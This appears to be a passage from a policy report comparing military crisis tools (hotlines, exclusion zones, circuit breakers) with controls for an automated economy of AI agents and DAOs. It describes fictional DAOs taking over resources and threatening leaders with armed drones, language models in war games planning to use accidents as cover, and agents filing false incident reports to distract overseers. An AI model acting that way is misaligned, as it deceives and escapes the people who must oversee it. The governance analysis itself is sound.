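| Measure | What it requires | Can a rival check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Shared rules for how machines behave near each other | Partly; conduct is visible, but rules for situations that haven't arisen yet are hidden in software |
| Marks or signals that show autonomy | Each machine shows whether a person or software is in control | The mark is easy to see, but a false one is hard to expose |
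| Exclusion zones | Certain machines stay out of named areas | Mostly, with radar and satellites, though it may be unclear whether a drone is armed |
| Signal for loss of control | Operators announce that they no longer control a machine | The signal is visible; whether control was really lost is not |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems | Militaries keep nuclear weapons off drones | Probably only with inspections |
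| Stronger testing | Militaries invest in testing, explain their methods and share standards | Visits and documents can show that a process exists, but say less about a given weapon |
| Code of conduct | Governments sign general principles | Hardly at all |

Exclusion zones look the most promising for preventing a flash war. A rival can see most violations, and two swarms that never come within range can't trigger each other. But the zones are hard to negotiate where they matter most, because the United States regards the Taiwan Strait as international waters and China does not.

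The loss-of-control signal is more useful than its row in the table suggests. Other governments will stop believing one that claims an accident too often, so each has a reason not to send false signals. Still, the language models in Payne's crisis games generated plans to use accidents as cover for their next move, and a human commander might do the same.

A country that holds back because it trusts an agreement is exposed if the other side cheats. According to the 2021 report, this could hurt democracies in particular, because their bureaucracies tend to enforce the agreements their governments sign. The 2024 report adds that in a crisis a government may treat a violation as grounds for hitting back harder, so having a rule that is broken could be worse than having no rule.

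One country can sometimes adopt these rules alone. If China won't agree to them, the 2024 report recommends that the United States put standard signals on its own drones and publish how they behave near other ships. A Chinese captain would then know what to expect from an American drone.

### US–China steps from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such agreement between the two countries' leaders, but it is narrow. It would not prevent a president from approving a launch because faulty software had reported an attack, or a navy's drones from starting a conventional battle by themselves. It also has no means of verification. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted by AsiaOne, considers it an important point of agreement but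 sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into systems connected with nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, two members of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published more detailed proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for very different amounts of autonomy.

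Jiang's third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, a defensive program responds to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But he acknowledged that such exchanges might be too fast for people to interrupt, so a call would mainly affect what the two governments did next. Sisson's rule would take effect earlier, if both sides followed it. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported on them a week before the summit.

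ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the US proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on the last day of the visit that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

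The next day, however, both governments said they had agreed to create an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though the leaders signed no detailed text on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round of the dialogue in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

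The military memorandum has had less attention than the AI forum, but it may matter more for flash war. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Bessent has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's advanced models. But a drone could mistake sunlight for a rocket without being anywhere near superintelligent, and its owner might not think to use the AI channel.

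#### Has the line opened?

By mid-November there was no public sign that the channel had been set up. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as something the two countries were establishing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning. The governments had not announced a date for the November talks either. Bessent speaks about the channel more than any other American official, but nobody has said that the Treasury will run it.

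Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that the State Department run the American side of a US-China hotline, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. They also want both sides to use the channel routinely, so that an emergency isn't the first time they use it.

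Their design deliberately excludes hostile acts that one state attributes to the other. The channel is therefore easier to agree on, and it suits cases where a model is stolen or a program escapes its owner's control. It suits a flash war less well, because the two sides would be arguing over whether a hostile act had taken place. Elmgren also co-wrote a broader proposal with Godek, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which would include military subgroups and adapt the existing defence line for AI incidents in the physical world. It is modelled on the agreement under which American and Chinese officers already meet to discuss encounters at sea. Those meetings have helped reduce dangerous manoeuvres, or at least given each side a way to raise complaints about them, but according to The Watch, a US military journal, the military talks of 2024 and 2025 did not produce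 a reliable crisis link.

#### Lonergan's assessment

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement as voluntary confidence-building measures and argues that the agreement should not be judged as arms control. The measures have no enforcement or verification, and they wouldn't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two.

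She finds some basis for cooperation. Both governments compete hard over AI and want its military advantages, but both also worry about its effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. China raised this concern in a 2021 position paper that warned of miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security, so the two sides may mean different things by risk.

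Her modest standard seems right. A channel without verification can still be valuable if a government wants to tell the truth about an accident and the other side is inclined to believe it. The Liberty messages of 1967 met both conditions. In 2001 and 2023 the first American message didn't get through, and nothing published about the new channel explains why Beijing would answer it.

### A circuit breaker for weapons

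In their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law on preventing a flash war, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a tool that would act during the fighting. Brown commands an infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician who used to work in finance, and Hamilton is a former bond trader and soldier.

A circuit breaker for military AI would need an escalation metric, a number that rises as more combatants, fronts and types of weapon join a conflict. International treaties would require every country to build the breaker into all its military AI. If the number rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision aids on every side. Surveillance systems would keep running so commanders could see what was happening and use the pause to think.

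The three authors themselves raise the most obvious objection, which is that there is no central authority. They propose putting the breaker inside each weapon and requiring it by treaty, so that no central authority has to act in a crisis.

This doesn't quite solve the problem, because each weapon would have to calculate the metric from its own side's data, and the two sides' counts could differ. Suppose the breaker trips when the two sides together have fired 100 missiles in a minute. One side counts 104 and pauses, while the other misses a few, counts 96, and keeps firing at an enemy that has stopped. The two sides could avoid this by sharing a signal that pauses both at once, but then each would have a strong reason to fake or jam it.

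The second objection is that a circuit breaker may favour the aggressor. A country could seize an island slowly enough to stay under the threshold, or reach its objective just before the pause and keep what it had taken. Brown, Gould and Hamilton reply that the metric could cover subtler forms of aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They acknowledge that defenders might sometimes lose a battle, but think keeping a skirmish from becoming a war is worth that loss.

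The first part of that reply is difficult to carry out because software would have to recognise which side was the defender. The two governments usually disagree about that, and lawyers may argue over it for years. The second part is honest but hard to accept. A country that expects to be attacked would be signing a treaty that could make it lose the opening battle, and for a small country that battle may decide the war.

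Verification is the hardest problem, and their article does not discuss it, though it cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation. That body's inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in 2023. Software is harder to verify because it can be changed after an inspection, whereas a chemical shell cannot be used again once it is destroyed. An inspector who found a working circuit breaker in a drone could not know whether its owner had replaced the software the next day. Even the chemical weapons treaty has been violated by a member, as Syria joined, declared its stockpile and went on using chemicals in its civil war.

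Militaries are also unlikely to show a rival the code that controls when their weapons stop firing, since the rival could learn from it exactly how to exploit them. A threshold known in advance could produce a magnet effect, as it did on China's stock market.

A more modest version avoids several of these problems. A military could limit how many drones its own swarm may launch before a person has to approve more. The swarm can count its own launches exactly, so the limit requires no estimate of the enemy's losses and no shared signal. In the earlier example, a ten-drone attack sets off replies that grow by 10 percent every ten seconds. If neither swarm may launch more than 50 drones without approval, the first one reaches its limit after about a minute, when the two sides have launched about 77 drones between them.

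The limit would work even if only one side adopted it, provided the other side's swarm was only reacting, because that swarm would have nothing left to react to. It would fail against an enemy who meant to attack, and the swarm that stopped would be exposed until its commander gave permission to continue. A government considering the limit has to decide whether it worries more about accidental escalation or a deliberate attack.

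Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that the Pentagon's AI office should simulate escalation and test circuit breakers before anyone negotiates a treaty. The simulations could compare the two versions, including cases in which one side cheats. They could also show whether a limit low enough to stop an accidental clash would still leave a swarm able to defend itself.

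## Whether military crisis tools carry over to economic settings

A hotline can help only when there are few parties, each knows who the others are, and someone on each side can order a stop. Both sides must also fear what will happen if nobody orders a stop, and be able to tell that a crisis has begun. Advance notice, rules for encounters, marking and inspection depend on most of the same conditions. An economy of many automated firms would meet some of them during a sudden breakdown but hardly any during drift.

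### Where an automated economy breaks the assumptions

Two governments need only one hotline between them. Connecting every pair in a group of *n* parties takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 10 for five firms and 1,770 for sixty. A central switchboard would need only sixty lines for sixty firms, but someone would have to run it and every firm would have to trust the operator. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that even with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

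Automated firms may also be hard to identify. Unlike navies, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) can change names. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an open market may have no authority that issues identities, so an agent that breaks a promise can return under a new identity.

Finding someone who can order a stop may be even harder. The firms in Critch's flash economy are DAOs, which have no managers. An early real one, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in a digital currency in 2016. That June, an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain roughly a third of the money, and nobody had the authority to halt the program. But the code already required a wait of several weeks before the attacker could spend any of it. This gave most of the people who ran the underlying network, Ethereum, time to agree to rewrite its records and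 return the money.

The parties in economic settings often don't fear the outcome either. Shoker and colleagues say that a hotline may require both sides to share values about the risk and to believe that talking reduces it. During drift, a family with a free house and a company with a cheap supplier have little to fear yet.

There may also be no event to recognise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and each firm profits from using unchecked work. Measured output rises while unwanted results build up unseen. The model is theoretical, so it can't show whether drift is under way, but it explains why the usual statistics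 might give no warning.

### Economic counterparts and how they have performed

Financial authorities have their own versions of the hotline. The oldest is a standing committee of bank supervisors in Basel, which the central banks of ten leading economies set up after authorities failed to coordinate the closure of the German bank Herstatt. On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed Herstatt at the end of their business day, when it was still morning in New York. Its trading partners had already paid it in marks and did not get the dollars it owed them. After the 2008 crisis, regulators went further and formed a crisis management group for each of the world's largest banks, made up of the authorities that would have to act together if it failed.

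The run on Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested these groups. Swiss, American and British authorities had planned for the bank's failure for years and were in close contact as depositors withdrew their money. The Swiss government set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by a rival, UBS, over a weekend. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, concluded that the preparation had been useful but that the authorities should communicate better with those outside the core group. Conditions were nearly ideal, since only one bank was involved, the few officials already knew each other and all wanted the panic to stop, and they had a clear deadline when markets opened on Monday morning.

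Central-bank swap lines are a stronger tool than military hotlines because they provide money the other side is short of, as well as contact. In a swap, the US Federal Reserve lends dollars to a foreign central bank in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two reverse the exchange later at the same rate. When investors rushed for dollars in March 2020, the Fed had standing lines with five central banks and quickly added temporary ones with nine more. Use peaked at about $449 billion that May, and dollar borrowing costs abroad fell.

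The nearest economic counterpart to advance notification is merger control. A 1976 US law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it. Before the law, the authorities often had to sue after the companies had combined, and in the case against El Paso Natural Gas, undoing the deal took 17 years. Merger notice gives the authorities time to object, rather than preventing a misunderstanding as notice of a missile test does.

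Rules govern encounters between trading programs. Since 2011 US brokers have had to limit the orders their systems send to exchanges, but this did not prevent the broker Knight Capital from losing about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In late July the firm had begun installing new software but missed one of its eight servers, which then ran old code that bought and sold shares without limit. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The regulator later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls. A rule for machines helps only if firms build it into every machine, and a person who steps in without understanding the fault can do further harm.

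Marking also has an economic counterpart in the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for every company that trades. Governments backed it after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Lehman had nearly 3,000 legal entities, and its trading partners struggled to work out which of them owed what. Many companies were slow to get a code until the European Union stopped its investment firms from trading for clients who lacked one. Marking may work better in an economy than it does at sea, because firms in a market can refuse to deal with an unmarked trader, while a drone's owner can't expect the enemy to refuse to fight an unmarked drone.

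Inspection has a long record in banking, with mixed results. By the time Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The examiners were used to giving banks months to respond, and they had not forced this one to fix the problems. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

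### The tools at day 60, day 150 and in year two

The analysis below is this report's own. It applies the five tools to the Production Web, Critch's dated story of a flash economy, which includes none of these tools. The table lists what might trigger each tool.

| Tool | Day 60 | Day 150 | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing | Anonymous news sites leak companies' secrets | Armed drones visit national leaders |
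| Advance notification | Nothing; the deals are too small | Plans for mines and large facilities | Plans for factories that build more factories |
| Rules for encounters | A DAO starts bargaining with a company | DAOs bargain with almost every major company | Three DAOs claim the same land |
| Marking | A company receives an email from a DAO | A news site hides who runs it | Little left to reveal |
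| Inspection | A DAO buys computing power to improve its bargaining | Officials try to trace the leaks | Defended factories keep inspectors out |

At day 60 there are dozens of DAOs, which earn commissions by arranging deals. An official who wanted to call someone could try CoinMart, the company that released the bargaining software, or the developers of each DAO. None of them would want to stop, and CoinMart wants as many transactions as possible because they raise the value of its currency. Still, this is the easiest time to make every DAO register an owner and label its messages, since there are few of them and none has a defended factory. A regulator would have to act quickly, because an inquiry that began on day 30, with five DAOs running, and took four months would not report until day 150.

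By then the people to call would be the heads of almost every major company. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that stopped alone would lose its cheap supplier while its rivals kept theirs. The leaks are a better trigger for intervention, because a securities regulator could ask whether anyone had traded on the secrets before they came out. That inquiry might expose the DAO behind a news site, but it would not give the regulator a reason to halt the DAOs' ordinary business, which is lawful and popular.

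The clearest trigger under existing law comes a little later, when a wealthy DAO buys control of major real estate companies. In the United States, deals of that size would require a merger notice and a waiting period. The notice would probably arrive on time, and the authorities would then have to decide whether the purchase was harmful. They would see falling house prices and probably approve it. In the first version of the Production Web, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes a related point about the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge a business practice mainly by its effect on buyers. Companies that give people cheap goods are very hard to challenge under that standard.

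In year two, armed drones threaten some of the leaders of nuclear-armed states. This is the first event that any government would recognise as a crisis, and a military hotline would suit it with almost no changes. The leaders could call each other, and they would want to resist. But their publics are celebrating the end of nuclear weapons, and the DAOs already supply much of what people need.

Military crisis tools protect rival parties from each other, but in the flash economy story the people who need protection are mostly bystanders. The three largest DAOs avoid conflict by dividing the Earth into sectors, much as two navies might agree on exclusion zones. A hotline between them might prevent a war while their factories went on using up farmland and water. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that better cooperation between agents can come at the expense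 of people outside the group.

### Why rival firms can't simply agree to hold back

Rival governments can lawfully agree to build fewer missiles or keep their drones apart, but rival companies may be breaking the law if they agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. The law is justified because agreements to compete less usually hurt customers.

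AI companies ran into this problem in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without one.

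Six days after the essay, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four firms in Buist v. Anthropic. They allege that the firms illegally agreed to slow down, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. A company that asks whether a safety agreement is legal may therefore create evidence against itself.

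The suit is far from certain to succeed. The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, and public statements by each of them that slower would be better don't necessarily amount to one. But a company's lawyers could still advise executives to stay silent, even if they don't expect to lose.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and object only to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The law permits each firm to slow down alone, but competition discourages this, and the law may forbid firms to slow down together. Rival militaries face the same pressure, but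 their governments can lawfully agree to hold back together.

#### Would a waiver help?

Competition officials in Washington have been skeptical of the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out new competitors. According to that article, the companies wanted a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington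 takes the lead.

Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but most of those surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that guidance from the authorities would help. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures.

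Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be in a closely similar position. If judges won't weigh public safety against lost competition, guidance from an agency may not protect a joint slowdown from a private lawsuit.

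Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to sharing information than to the mutual restraint that drift would require. In 2014 US competition authorities said that companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, a firm that calls a rival to say "our agents are malfunctioning, please block them" should run little risk. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law therefore probably leaves room for an economic hotline.

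A law that slowed every company equally would avoid the obstacle, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for such a law. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and an American law would not bind competitors in other countries.

### Proposals for AI agents

Two sets of proposals come closer to what a fast automated economy would need. Chan and colleagues describe technical systems outside the agents and compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driving lessons. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) how separate a market of AI agents should be from the rest of the economy. Neither set is meant as arms control, but most of the proposals reproduce something militaries already use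 or have considered.

| Proposal | Military function it reproduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs linked to a legal owner | Marking of autonomous systems | Reach only agents whose developers take part |
| Certificates of an agent's properties | Inspection | The certifier may not really check |
| Incident reports | Hotline and notification centre | Nobody has to respond |
| Separate channels for agents | Exclusion zone | Agents can use ordinary websites instead |
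| Automated overseers that freeze accounts | Circuit breaker | Overseers may share the agents' blind spots |
| Binding commitments between agents | Mutual limits on forces | Rivals who use them to hold back may break antitrust law |
| Limits on links with the wider economy | Exclusion zone | No single actor controls the boundary |

#### Identity and certificates

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, an agent would carry an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. The identifier could link the agent to a person or company responsible for it, and the link could stay private unless a court or another authorised party needed it. If the agent split a harmful job among several helper programs, the identifier could connect them all to the original agent.

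The difficulty is covering every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no reason to issue them to anyone else's, and nobody running an agent at home has to apply for one. Tomašev and colleagues mention the tougher option of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Europe's experience with the company code suggests this could work, at least where most business goes through firms that a regulator already supervises.

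Certificates would let an agent prove, for instance, that a person regularly reviews its actions. Chan and colleagues give the cautionary example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies in the early days of the web, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. People who stop checking for themselves because of a false certificate are worse off than if there were no certificate.

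#### Incident reports

Agents could also report on the other agents they deal with. This would help because a developer may not see what its agent does to someone else's, and nobody can monitor an agent that runs on a private computer. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting schemes collect information only from people, and that no government or industry has committed to acting on reports made to schemes run by civil society groups. If agents could file reports, they could flood the system with false ones, perhaps to distract the authorities from a real incident.

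Participants in Shoker and colleagues' workshop could not settle which events should count as incidents. A sudden failure, such as a program locking out a million customers, is easier to classify than a gradual change, such as companies replacing their suppliers with software. The ten-thousandth company to do so is not plainly an incident, even if it matters more in the long run than the lockout.

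#### Separate channels and market boundaries

An agent channel would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's, so that a service could close the channel if a harmful program began to spread and keep serving its human customers. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity to set up such channels might not last, because agents would use them voluntarily only while they had trouble with websites built for people. OpenAI's Operator could already buy goods through an ordinary browser.

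Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" to describe how strongly an agent market is connected to the human economy. A completely sealed market would be useless because its agents couldn't buy or sell real things. But a partial barrier, such as a separate currency with limits on converting it into ordinary money, might keep a crash among agents from spreading.

Critch's DAOs already have a separate currency, so a limit on converting it is easy to try out. Suppose governments let DAOs change no more than $100 million a day into ordinary money. At invented prices, wages of $200 a day for 100,000 carpenters would cost $20 million, and materials for 10,000 houses a day at $50,000 each would cost another $500 million, so the free housing project would have to be far smaller. Unlike a hotline, the limit would slow drift even if no one noticed the drift.

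The limit would fail if timber merchants accepted the DAOs' currency directly, and many would want to. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that permeability results from everyone's choices together, so changing it means solving a collective action problem, in which each person does better by ignoring the limit while the others respect it. A government could forbid merchants to take the currency, but that might anger everyone waiting for a free house.

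Their plan for supervision is more clearly a tool for sudden crises. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. A second layer of software could freeze an account or transaction while it gathered evidence, and only the hardest cases would go to people. This would be fast enough for a sudden crisis, and freezing one account is much milder than closing a market. Catalini and colleagues object to the general approach of having AI check AI, because systems with similar training may miss the same errors and create false confidence. Overseers of a different design, built by a different company, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

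### The case for using the tools in sudden cascades

Schneier on Security describes a fictional breakdown in July 2028 that starts with a bug at one internet provider and meets the conditions for a hotline surprisingly well. The important parties are cloud companies, power utilities and stock exchanges, which regulators can list in advance. Each has staff who can override its agents. Everybody is losing money or without power, so nobody doubts that it is a crisis.

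The cascade also depends on cloud companies' agents mistaking a rush of new customers for a cyberattack, the kind of misunderstanding that hotlines are good at clearing up. The failed provider could have explained the rush in one sentence, much as President Johnson used the hotline in 1967 to explain US aircraft movements to Moscow.

A phone call might still be too slow, but the provider could publish a notice that other companies' agents must check before they lock anyone out. Attackers would try to fake such notices, so the agents would need to verify the sender, and identities could help with this. Testing could also help. The article suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results, and that governments require or encourage this because companies may not want to share data with each other. Rival militaries can hardly do the same because their software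 is secret.

The line also has to keep working during the crisis. In November 1988 a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Many administrators disconnected their machines to protect them, which cut them off from the people working on a fix. A warning with instructions for stopping the program got stuck in the overloaded network. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for the first Computer Emergency Response Team, a group of experts anyone could contact in an emergency. Many countries now have one, and participants in Shoker and colleagues' workshop suggested a similar body for AI incidents.

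The military tools probably carry over to economic cascades, with two changes. Companies should communicate through a central body, because separate lines between every pair of companies would be unmanageable, and machines should be able to read and send the most urgent messages.

### The case for standing limits against drift

A hotline is little help against drift because there is no clear moment to call, and the people who could refuse each deal benefit from it. Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment from their proposals. That is reasonable for engineers designing an ID system, but it means that the most detailed plan for governing agents isn't meant to address drift.

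A standing limit applies all the time, so nobody has to detect a crisis before it takes effect. Since 1994, for example, US law has generally barred a bank from buying another if the combined company would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. The authorities don't have to show that the purchase would hurt anyone. A similar rule could cap the share of farmland, fresh water or electricity that automated firms may control. In the Production Web scenario, limiting control of these resources would matter more than any cap on profits, because people die when they lose food, water and oxygen.

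Governments tend to make exceptions to limits of this kind under pressure. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10 percent of deposits when it bought First Republic Bank in May 2023, but the purchase was allowed because the law exempts acquisitions of failing banks. Regulators in a flash economy would face similar pressure to make exceptions whenever an automated firm offered to rescue a bankrupt water company. Sixty DAOs could also each stay just under a cap while far exceeding it together, and regulators could not prevent this unless they knew which DAOs belonged together.

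Competition policy is an uncertain remedy. It could stop a few automated firms from buying everything, which would preserve suppliers that people could fall back on. To do this, courts and agencies would have to look beyond prices and ask whether customers could still leave. But competitive pressure to produce drives the events in Critch's story, and breaking three giant DAOs into 300 small ones might increase that pressure. Critch wants to reduce it to a tolerable level, which is close to the opposite of what competition authorities usually try to do.

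Catalini and colleagues would rather change incentives by making firms pay for the damage their unchecked agents cause, which would give firms a reason to check more. Liability works best when a victim can identify the harm and who caused it, which may be hard after thousands of small deals. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund the means of checking as a public good, which seems useful even if no one can later prove fault.

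One military practice may be worth copying even for drift. Moscow and Washington tested their hotline and held their naval meetings on a fixed schedule, even when nothing was wrong. Regulators could likewise hold scheduled reviews and, during each one, switch off some automated suppliers for a day to see whether people could still get food, power and medicine. This would measure dependence directly, which prices don't. The drills would have to happen more than once a year, because in Critch's story the first yearly drill would come after the DAOs had begun building their defended facilities.
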